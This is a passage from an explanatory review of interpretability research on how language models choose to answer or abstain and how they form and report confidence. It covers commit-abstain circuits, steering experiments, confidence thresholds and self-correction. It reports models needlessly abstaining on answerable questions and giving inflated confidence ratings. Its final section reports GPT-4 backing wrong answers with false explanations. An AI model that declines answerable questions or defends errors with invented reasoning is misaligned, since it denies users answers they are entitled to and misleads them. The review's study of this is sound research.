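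The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, and it beat chance in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The lowest AUROC was 0.640, for Llama 3B on SQuAD 2.0, and the highest was 0.913, for Qwen 9B on MuSiQue. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin on the answering side of zero.

The researchers describe this as overcommitment, but their figures show about as much error in the other direction. Averaged over the ten models, the margin favoured abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 9B gave the fewest unsupported answers, at 11% of unanswerable questions, but it also leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4B gave unsupported answers to 41% of unanswerable questions and leaned towards abstaining on 25% of answerable ones. Models differ in which way they lean, so a low rate of unsupported answers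 may only mean that a model declines often. Whether an internal confidence threshold causes these differences is a separate question.

### Finding the components that matter

A model has hundreds of heads and feed-forward steps, and most contribute little to this choice. To find the ones that matter, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method from Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*. Each candidate component gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts all the gates together to minimise

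loss = −average of s(x) · Δ(x)

where s(x) is +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. The optimiser therefore looks for gates that widen the gap between the two kinds of question.

A gate might end up open simply because it makes no difference, so the researchers ran the procedure again under two opposite pressures, one pushing every gate open and the other pushing every gate shut. If a component doesn't matter, its gate follows the pressure both times. The researchers labeled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the push to close it, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed shut despite the push to open it. The "commit-abstain circuit" included only components that got the same label in at least 8 of 10 runs from different random starting points. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Adding up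 only their contributions gave the correct sign of the margin 88% of the time.

The labels are easy to misread because the optimiser responds to the difference between a component's average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of which way the component pushes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting because closing its gate widens the gap between them.

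### Early commitment and late correction

In all ten models, commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones, although the two groups were almost equally spread out in Gemma 4B. The running total of contributions shows the same pattern without relying on these labels. On questions where the model abstained, the total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply below zero. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising through 90% of the layers, and the drop that followed was too late and too small to make the model abstain.

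This seems to conflict with research that finds abstention much earlier in the network. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the hidden states behind "I don't know" with those behind refusals of harmful requests. At the last prompt token, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most similar between a quarter and halfway through the layers, and features specific to each kind became prominent later. They conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it is determined afterward. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity features also peak well before the final layers.

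Abstention may affect the token scores only in late layers even if the network has had the relevant information for many layers, because the margin counts only what each component's output adds directly to the two token scores. A middle-layer component may detect that a name is unfamiliar and affect the reply only through later layers that use its output. The margin then attributes the effect to those later layers. Results from Gemma-4-12B give some support for a separate late step. Brzezinka found that, among unfamiliar names, the middle-layer familiarity score was little help in predicting which ones the model would decline, but late layers at the same token predicted it well.

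### Removing and amplifying the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues tested the circuit by removing its components and checking which questions changed sides.

| Components removed | Abstain to answer | Answer to abstain | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

The top row looks like what the theory predicts only because of two models. Removing the abstention-promoting components moved 53% of questions from abstaining to answering in Llama 3B and 45% in Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, an average of about 9% moved in each direction.

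The bottom row is stranger, since removing components labeled as promoting answering made the models answer more. The labeling method could explain this. Suppose a component contributes −0.5 to the margin on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones. The method would label it commitment-promoting because its contribution is higher on answerable questions. But removing it would raise the margin on all questions, and most on the unanswerable ones, where the model should abstain. The model would then answer more often and its AUROC would fall, as the researchers observed.

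It can't be the full explanation, however, because amplifying the same components also produced more answers. Multiplying the components' outputs by up to 3 reduced the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained from 32% to 21%, and raised the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 30% to 42%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had the reverse effect, raising abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 42% and reducing answers to unanswerable ones from 30% to 20%. These moderate changes are the best evidence that the circuit influences the choice as its labels suggest.

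Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs by as much as 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones left most unsupported answers in place. The researchers take this as a sign that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention on their own. But a multiplier that large makes the amplified outputs dominate the hidden state, and the model may then favour an arbitrary token. Since only 17 tokens count as abstaining, almost any arbitrary token would register as an answer. The asymmetry could therefore come partly from how the study defines the two sets of tokens.

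### A classifier trained on the circuit

If the margin is a sum, adding up its parts may lose information. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the circuit's components, using labels for whether each question was answerable. The network was 81.4% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. The mean AUROC rose by 8.2 points, so the improvement doesn't come only from a better cut-off. A plain logistic regression achieved most of the gain, and a network trained on random components from outside the circuit was barely more accurate than the margin.

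In one case, Ministral 3B read a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's leading figures lost their seats, and was then asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, strongly in favour of abstaining, but components outside the circuit brought the full margin to about +1.4, in favour of answering. The classifier gave the question a 17% chance of being answerable. The model replied "Labour's key figures did not return", which arguably corrects the false premise, but a measure based on the first token cannot capture that correction.

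The classifier was most accurate on KUQ (92%) and much less accurate on SQuAD 2.0 (75%) and MuSiQue (77%), where the answer depends on what a passage contains. Questions about unsolved problems often look different from ordinary trivia, so part of the KUQ result may come from recognising a type of question. A classifier that reads only the question's text would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one. On two benchmarks it was not trained on, the classifier still outperformed the sign of the margin for every model, by an average of 6.9 points.

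### What the 97.6% agreement shows

The sign of the margin matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases. Because the models always took the most probable token, a positive margin guarantees that the reply opens with an answering token. The match rate therefore shows that replies nearly always remain what they open as, whether an answer or an abstention. It does not show that the model decided whether to answer before it wrote anything. Most of the exceptions were replies that began with an answer and reversed partway through.

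That is still informative, since the models could have switched between answering and abstaining more often after the first token. But the replies were at most 256 tokens long and came from instruction-tuned models that mostly answer straight away. In a model that reasons first, the opening token may only begin a chain of thought, and its margin would be a poor predictor of the eventual answer. Sampling would also weaken the link between the margin and the outcome. At a margin of +0.5, the best answering token is only about 1.6 times as probable as the best abstaining one, so the model could answer a question on one run and abstain on another.

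The larger difference is between questions that have no answer and questions whose answer the model doesn't know. Nguyen and colleagues studied the first kind and say explicitly that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions. If one model opens with "Mich" and another with "John" on the award question, both have a positive margin, and the study would count both as correctly choosing to answer. The AUROC of 0.811 is for detecting unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how well the method detects that a model doesn't know an answer.

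Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differed only in the phrase that should trigger abstention. For example, one question asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its counterpart asked who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. Other pairs asked about a film with and without the year that distinguishes it from another film of the same title. In Qwen3-4B, steering in the middle layers with the direction from one kind of question also changed how often the model abstained on the other kinds. But an invented novel has no author, so this comparison doesn't cover real facts that the model doesn't know.

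Ferrando and colleagues came closer to testing that. They set aside the questions that a Gemma chat model declined and compared its right answers with its wrong ones, using features read just before the reply began. The feature that best separated the two had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. The model answered these questions even when the feature was strongly active.

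## Whether confidence causes the model to abstain

Confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. To abstain, a model also needs a rule for acting on that estimate. Two models with the same confidence in an answer can behave differently if one answers whenever its confidence is above 40% and the other only when it is above 75%.

Kumaran and colleagues put their two-stage account, in which the model forms a confidence C and then compares it with a threshold T, into an equation:

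P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. At C = T, the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The policy temperature τ sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering around that point. With τ near zero, the model always abstains when C is below T and answers when C is above it.

If the account is right, altering C by steering or T by instruction should change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues tried both in a four-phase experiment.

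### The same questions with and without an abstain option

The researchers turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with one right option and three wrong ones per question. In their example, the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award, the options are Linus Pauling, "Michael Sugeno", Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate, which is less plausible than the others. In Phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B each answered 1,000 questions with a single digit and could not abstain.

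Confidence in this phase is the corrected probability of the chosen digit. The models' raw probabilities were far too high, so the researchers divided the raw scores by a constant fitted on 1,000 other questions. With Gemma's constant of 5.1, an option that scores 3 points higher than another is only 1.8 times as probable, instead of 20 times.

Phase 2 added a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% of all the questions in Phase 1. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis, so the results describe models that do abstain when given the option.

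To see whether Phase 1 confidence predicts Phase 2 abstention, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the equation

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

The difficulty score is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so a higher score means an easier question. Rearranging the equation into the two-stage form gives the threshold and the policy temperature:

T = −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty) / β_C and τ = 1 / |β_C|

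For Gemma, the fitted values of β₀, β_C and β_D were 2.692, −5.575 and −0.837. At the average difficulty score of 0.66,

T = (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575 = 0.384

τ = 1 / 5.575 = 0.18

With these values, Gemma should abstain 61% of the time when its confidence is 30%, and 23% of the time when it is 60%.

Confidence predicted abstention better than anything else the researchers tried, including difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and ten numbers summarising the question's wording. In GPT-4o, its standardised effect was at least nine times as large as that of any other predictor. Confidence alone still left a lot unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the text representation they came from, so this was a weak test of whether models abstain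 in response to wording.

I wouldn't read much into the threshold yet. A logistic curve that falls as confidence rises has a 50% point whether or not the network compares confidence with a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues partly accept this, since they present the two stages as a description of what the model computes and make no claim about how the network implements it.

Another worry is that the confidence comes from a separate run with a different prompt. The researchers did this on purpose, because offering the option to abstain affects the probabilities of the answers. They also checked whether the model's preferred answer stayed the same between runs. GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice was still the most probable of the four real options in 82% of Phase 2 trials. The match was worse on questions where models abstained. For DeepSeek, it was 92% when the model answered and 67% when it abstained.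 The researchers take this as a sign that low confidence makes the model reassess the options. A simpler explanation is that the top options on low-confidence questions have similar probabilities, so almost any change to the prompt can change which one is most probable.

### Steering Gemma

Prediction leaves open whether confidence causes abstention, so Phase 3 intervened on it. For each Phase 2 question, the researchers computed

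m = (probability of the best real option) − (probability of abstaining)

They took 25 questions with a high m and 25 with a low m, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the high group, the best option averaged 0.64 and abstaining averaged 0.12. In the low group, the averages were 0.29 and 0.27. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states at the last prompt token as the steering vector. They then added this vector, or its negative, at the same position while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

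Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering vectors were at most 6% as long as the hidden states they modified, so this was a much smaller intervention than Ferrando and colleagues used on their entity features.

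Accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. As a share of all 500 questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50% and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. So roughly half of the additional answers were right, not much below Gemma's 55% when it had to answer everything in Phase 1. Steering greatly changed how often Gemma answered, but the questions it stopped answering were only a little harder for it than the ones it still answered.

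### Did steering change confidence or the choice itself?

Steering might change the model's confidence or the rule it uses to decide whether to abstain at a given confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tried to distinguish these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They measured confidence by the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining, and the rule by how much the curve relating confidence to abstention had moved.

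One unit of steering raised the confidence measure by 0.11, and each unit of that measure lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 5.15. The product, calculated from unrounded values, is −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The change in the rule accounted for −0.22, or 26.2%, and a direct effect of −0.32 remained. The three effects add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds don't add exactly, so the percentages are only a rough guide to relative size.

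I think this analysis shows much less than it seems to. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than the best real option. The confidence measure is the change in m, and any vector that makes Gemma switch between answering and abstaining has to change m, whatever else it does. The quantity m is also very close to the commit-abstain margin of Nguyen and colleagues, but uses probabilities instead of raw scores.

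The multiple-choice format makes this hard to avoid, because the digits for abstaining and for the answers share the probability at a single token. Before steering, the best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. If a question had exactly those values and only the score for abstaining rose, by 1 point after the correction, the probability of abstaining would rise to 0.48 and that of the best option would fall to 0.26, even though the scores for the answers had not changed. In the mediation analysis, this would count as a large loss of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between changes in the two probabilities, which they describe as a coherent redistribution of confidence, but some of that correlation must arise because the probabilities add up to 1.

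The steering vector has a similar problem, since the researchers also chose its 50 questions by m. The vector may represent a preference for abstaining as well as, or instead of, low confidence. Itai and colleagues built a direction to represent abstention itself, and it also changes how often a model abstains. A change in the abstention rate therefore can't show whether a vector represents abstention or confidence.

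Kumaran and colleagues reply that a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be used, so that it acts on the confidence that guides the choice. Their selection of questions also weakens the objection, because Gemma answered all 50 correctly, so the vector does not contrast answering with abstaining, or right answers with wrong ones. But in the low group Gemma was nearly tied between its best answer and abstaining, so the contrast still includes how close it came to abstaining.

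The effect was largest at layer 31, about halfway through the network. The researchers take this as evidence that confidence exists well before the output scores. It also makes it less likely that the vector merely promotes the digit 5, but it doesn't rule out that the vector promotes a more general tendency to abstain, which could also form in the middle layers.

### Telling the model which threshold to use

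Phase 4 tried to change the rule rather than the hidden states. The prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, give the answer if that likelihood was above a threshold, and otherwise output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for help. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

All four models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they answered. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a statistical model that already included the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. This is some of the better evidence that confidence and the threshold are separable inputs to the decision, because the researchers set the threshold directly and measured confidence beforehand.

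The models did not follow the instruction literally, however. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the instructed threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain was

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with confidence in percent. At 80% confidence this is about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at 80%. The table compares this switching point with how the models behaved in Phase 2.

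| Model | Abstained in Phase 2 | Threshold inferred from Phase 2 | Switching point in Phase 4 at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |

The 77% figure for GPT-4o is doubtful. Kumaran and colleagues say it comes from their confidence-only fit, but the coefficients they report for that fit give 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%.

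Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect overall. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. So Gemma can apply a threshold given in the prompt, but it may not do so even when the instruction is reasonable.

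The two stages are also harder to separate when confidence is measured in Phase 4 itself. GPT-4o's confidence in that phase predicted its abstentions very well (a correlation of −0.91), and the instructed threshold then had little further influence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this later confidence already includes the effect of the instruction, which is why they rely on Phase 1. The clear separation between confidence estimate and threshold therefore comes from combining two runs, and nobody has observed the two stages separately within a single run.

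Following a stated confidence cut-off is easier than working out a sensible one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested several frontier models under penalties for wrong answers. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that abstaining was often the best strategy. If that holds generally, models may have usable confidence estimates but a poor rule for acting on them.

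### Two measures of confidence, and something else

In Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues also measured verbal confidence by showing each model its own answer in a separate run and asking it to pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, verbal confidence and log-probability confidence together predicted abstention better than either did alone. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the pseudo-R² was 0.044 with only the control variables, 0.153 with log-probability confidence added, 0.148 with verbal confidence added and 0.215 with both. The two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), and verbal confidence was worse at predicting whether an answer was right.

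The model gives its confidence rating in a separate run, after answering, so the rating itself can't have caused the choice in Phase 2. The rating and the choice must have some common source. In Gemma, the hidden state at the last prompt token of Phase 1 predicted both verbal confidence (R² = 0.39) and log-probability confidence (R² = 0.58). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both measures partly reflect a richer internal confidence.

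That hidden state also predicted abstention in Phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. They don't know what this extra information is. It could be part of the richer confidence, or it could be a tendency to be cautious about certain kinds of options, which would affect abstention without being an estimate of anything. It doesn't seem to be better knowledge of whether the answer is right, because a correctness probe at the same position reached an AUROC of only 0.59 and didn't help predict abstention once both confidence measures were included.

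### Answering first and abstaining later

One way to avoid the competition between digits is to have the model answer before offering it the option to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this by showing models a question with their earlier answer and asking whether to give that answer to a user or abstain.

Kumaran built the steering vectors from the post-answer token in Gemma 4 31B, using a prompt that never mentioned abstaining. Contrasting answers given with high and low verbal confidence produced one vector, and Kumaran removed the part that overlapped with a similar vector for log-probability confidence. Adding the remaining vector at the end of the later prompt, in the low-confidence direction, made the model abstain more. Adding it in the high-confidence direction had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained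 on only about 15% of questions without steering. The log-probability vector also changed the abstention rate after its overlap with the verbal-confidence vector was removed.

This answers the objection that the vectors came from trials with an abstain option. But a probe on the same post-answer states predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right. A vector from those states could therefore encode whether the model will abstain, even before the prompt offers that choice. Kumaran describes the state more as readiness to commit to the answer than as an estimate of its correctness.

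The new design also tests a different kind of abstention, in which the model withholds an answer it has already produced. A chat model that opens with "I don't know" has written no answer to assess, so the causal evidence for that case still comes from the steering in Phase 3.

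## When the model works out how confident it is in a finished answer

A model that has just written "John Hopfield" can rate its confidence in that answer if a user asks. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues compare two accounts of where the rating comes from. Under just-in-time computation, the model starts to assess its answer only when asked for a rating. Under cached retrieval, it assesses the answer as it finishes writing, stores the result, and retrieves it if asked.

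### What each hypothesis predicts

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and short trivia questions. The researchers collected the model's answers, then pasted each question and answer into a new prompt. They added a line break (the post-answer token) after the answer, followed by instructions to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model produced its rating at the final colon (the rating position). Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

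The hidden states at the line break can't reflect the confidence request, because the request comes after it. If the model computes confidence only on request, these states may describe the question and the answer but can't contain a confidence estimate, so adding a "high confidence" direction to them should not change the rating. If the model instead stores an estimate earlier and retrieves it when asked (cached retrieval), adding the direction should raise the rating.

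Cached retrieval also predicts that interventions should work at lower layers at the line break than at the rating position. For example, if the rating position collects the stored estimate in layers 30 to 35, a change to the line break at layer 25 is early enough to affect the rating, but a change at layer 40 is too late.

However, the prompt first introduces a question and Gemma's earlier answer to it, which makes some kind of follow-up likely even before the request appears. The experiments can show that Gemma assesses its answer without an explicit request, but not that it does so in every ordinary conversation.

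### Changing the state after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector by contrasting 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector does not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding the vector at the post-answer token raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the rating position, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the control position, the token just after the line break.

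The researchers say their interventions kept the hidden states within the normal range. Their figures show that the stronger steering moved them slightly outside it, but shifting the control token just as far had no effect on the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect of steering.

Steering shows that the post-answer state can influence the rating. Activation patching tests how much of the rating that state can support by itself. The researchers replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model. On questions where Gemma had been confident, its rating fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer, and measured

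recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the post-answer token recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token. If corruption had lowered the confidence from 0.85 to 0.05, this recovery would raise it to only about 0.24. A single hidden state therefore contains part of the assessment even when the model can't read the answer. The low figure is expected because the corruption still affected every other position and layer.

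Noising reverses this test. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the post-answer state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. So Gemma normally uses the state but doesn't depend on it completely.

All of this could still happen if the post-answer token stored only the answer, and the model rated its confidence later, at the rating position. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by swapping states between questions. Suppose Gemma is almost certain that Paris is the capital of France but doubts that Hopfield won the 2010 award, and the researchers copy its post-answer state from the Paris question into the Hopfield prompt. If that state contains only the answer "Paris", the swap should disrupt the rating somewhat, about as much as a state from another doubtful answer would.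 If it contains Gemma's confidence, the rating for Hopfield should rise.

Ratings moved towards the model's confidence on the question that supplied the state, and they moved more than in swaps between questions with equal confidence. The effect peaked at layer 26. The shift makes it very unlikely that the state holds only the content of a particular answer. It doesn't show whether the state holds confidence or another general property that accompanies confidence, such as how familiar an answer is, because familiarity could transfer between questions in the same way.

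### Tracing the route to the rating

The remaining experiments blocked attention between chosen positions, so that one could no longer get information directly from another. Blocking the rating position from the question or the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from the control token. Blocking it from the post-answer token made no difference either, but more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between that token and the rating position, and any of them could have carried the information.

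Kumaran and colleagues therefore switched to a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating position to question and answer | About 10%, as in the control | None |
| Rating position to post-answer token | About 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Post-answer token to answer | About 20% | 22 to 28 |

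The layers fit a sequence in which the post-answer token reads the answer first and the rating position reads the post-answer token afterwards.

These results rule out the version of just-in-time computation in which the rating position itself goes back to the question and the answer. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that they rule out just-in-time computation in general, but in the long prompt the instruction tokens also come after the answer and could assess it once the request has begun. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the post-answer token read it reduced this to 40%. A good deal of the information evidently takes other routes, so although Kumaran and colleagues allow for several pathways, their description of cached retrieval as the dominant one may be a little strong.

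### Why steering before the answer did nothing

Steering, patching and noising at the colon just before the answer, which is the last prompt token when the model answers a question, did not affect the confidence rating. Steering at the first token of the answer didn't affect it either, but steering at the last token did. A probe at the colon explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the post-answer token.

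This is compatible with the abstention experiments, where steering Gemma at the last prompt token greatly changed how often it declined to answer. In those experiments, that token directly produced the choice between answering and abstaining. In the rating experiments, the answer was already in the prompt, so changing the state before "John" could not make Gemma write a different name. The change could affect the rating only if later tokens drew confidence information from that position, and they apparently don't. If Gemma were still writing its answer, the same change might lead to another name and so to another rating.

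The result is also compatible with a correctness signal at the last prompt token, because forecasting whether a model will answer a question correctly differs from assessing one particular answer. Suppose the correct answer is Sugeno, and a model gives it in six samples out of ten and Hopfield in the other four. The best forecast is 0.6 whichever name the model goes on to give, but a good assessment of the finished answer might be 0.9 for Sugeno and 0.2 for Hopfield. A rating that relied on the earlier forecast would miss that difference. Consistent with this, *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on local devices, found that hidden states after the answer predicted correctness better than those before it, although its training also targeted the later state.

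*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) gives more direct evidence of two separate quantities. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one probe predicted the model's accuracy (R² = 0.55) and another predicted its stated confidence (R² = 0.85). The probes' directions were almost at right angles, whereas two directions for the same quantity should have a cosine similarity near 1. The angle depended on the method, however, and when the researchers computed directions from contrasting groups instead, the cosine similarity was 0.26 if the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 if it asked the model to solve the problem and rate itself together.

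The format of the question also affects how soon the model can form its confidence. In the multiple-choice experiments on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues could predict Gemma's later verbal confidence moderately well from the last prompt token, but hardly at all from the end of the question, before the options. The options give the model candidate answers to assess before it answers, whereas with an open question the text contains no candidate until the model writes one.

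### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have a similar debate about people. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider someone who must say whether a pattern is moving left or right. An internal signal X_act drives the choice, with positive values meaning "right", and a signal X_conf drives the confidence. They compare three models:

first-order: X_conf = X_act

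post-decisional: X_conf = X_act + X_new

second-order: X_conf and X_act are distinct but related signals

Suppose the signal averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. If X_act is +0.5, the person answers "right", and the probability of being correct is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. In the first-order model, confidence can't fall below 50%, because any evidence that favoured "left" would also have changed the answer to "left", so a person who feels unsure still can't recognise that the answer is probably wrong.

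New evidence after the choice can push confidence below 50%. If X_new is −1.5, the total becomes −1, and confidence in "right" drops to 1 / (1 + e^2), or 12%. A second-order system's confidence can also fall below 50%. The system treats its own choice as evidence, much as an observer would if they knew the person was usually correct. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence stayed at about 0.7 even when X_conf favoured neither direction.

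For a language model, the nearest equivalent of X_act is the set of probabilities that produced the answer. On a first-order account, verbal confidence would be read from those probabilities. If the model always writes its most probable token, confidence read this way could never favour a different one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, therefore try to explain self-correction with second-order confidence.

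Log-probabilities explain little of the confidence Gemma states. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these six measures explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence. Adding the post-answer state explained another 38 percentage points. The 38 points are probably an underestimate, because their separately tuned probe at the same position reached about 75%.

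The researchers interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The information is clearly different, but it doesn't make the ratings more accurate. The mean log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the ratings did. The state may also represent something other than an estimate of truth, such as readiness to stand by an answer, which Kumaran proposed in later work. The results also don't exclude the post-decisional model, since reading back a finished answer could supply new evidence without a separate evaluating system.

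Some of the stated confidence seems to arise instead just before the model gives its rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, had given high confidence ratings. They traced the inflated ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, that act at the final token before the rating. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones.

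According to Zhao and colleagues, these components respond to the model's chosen answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. The cases they chose favour that finding, because they looked for the components using answers where substituting the correct one made the model less confident. Both results could still hold if a model stores an assessment after its answer and then inflates it when it produces the number. Nobody has yet tested both steps in the same model.

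### Other models and longer replies

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main interventions on Gemma using a confidence scale from 0 to 100, and also on maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions. The post-answer token again affected the ratings more than the token after it, although on the exam questions only one direction of the swap had a clear effect. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same general pattern across its 28 layers, but steering had a weaker effect.

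The reasoning model Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, is a harder case because it writes a chain of thought before its answer. After the question, reasoning and answer were corrupted, restoring the post-answer state brought back much of the model's confidence. Swapping that state also changed its ratings, but adding noise to it had no effect. Information about the eventual rating built up through the chain of thought, and probes could read it about as well at the chain's last token as at the post-answer token. Magistral seems to have several copies of the assessment, some formed before it states its final answer, which would explain why adding noise to the post-answer state had no effect.

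The answers in the trivia experiments were usually a few tokens long, so the line break came directly after the one claim the model had to rate. A paragraph with five claims has no equivalent position. The model might store an assessment after each claim, combine them at the end, or do neither. The researchers also didn't test whether small differences in wording, or an instruction to sound uncertain, would change the stored state or only the number the model reports.

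## Noticing and taking back a wrong answer

Suppose a model has answered the award question with "John Hopfield". If a user asks whether that is right and the model says no, it has detected an error. If it then names Sugeno, it has corrected the error. A model retracts the answer if it takes it back without being asked, whether or not it gives the right name. A model may detect the error but have no better name to offer, or it may reject Hopfield when asked but not retract the answer on its own.

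### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They wrote 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of one-way flights connects two cities. GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17%, and both followed their wrong answers with false explanations. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

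Zhang and colleagues called this hallucination snowballing. When they asked the models about the false supporting claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They argue that a single pass through the network can't do a long series of steps, such as testing one divisor after another, so a model that opens with "Yes" or "No" will sometimes pick the wrong one. That word then stays in the text, and a justification is the most coherent way to continue. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time.

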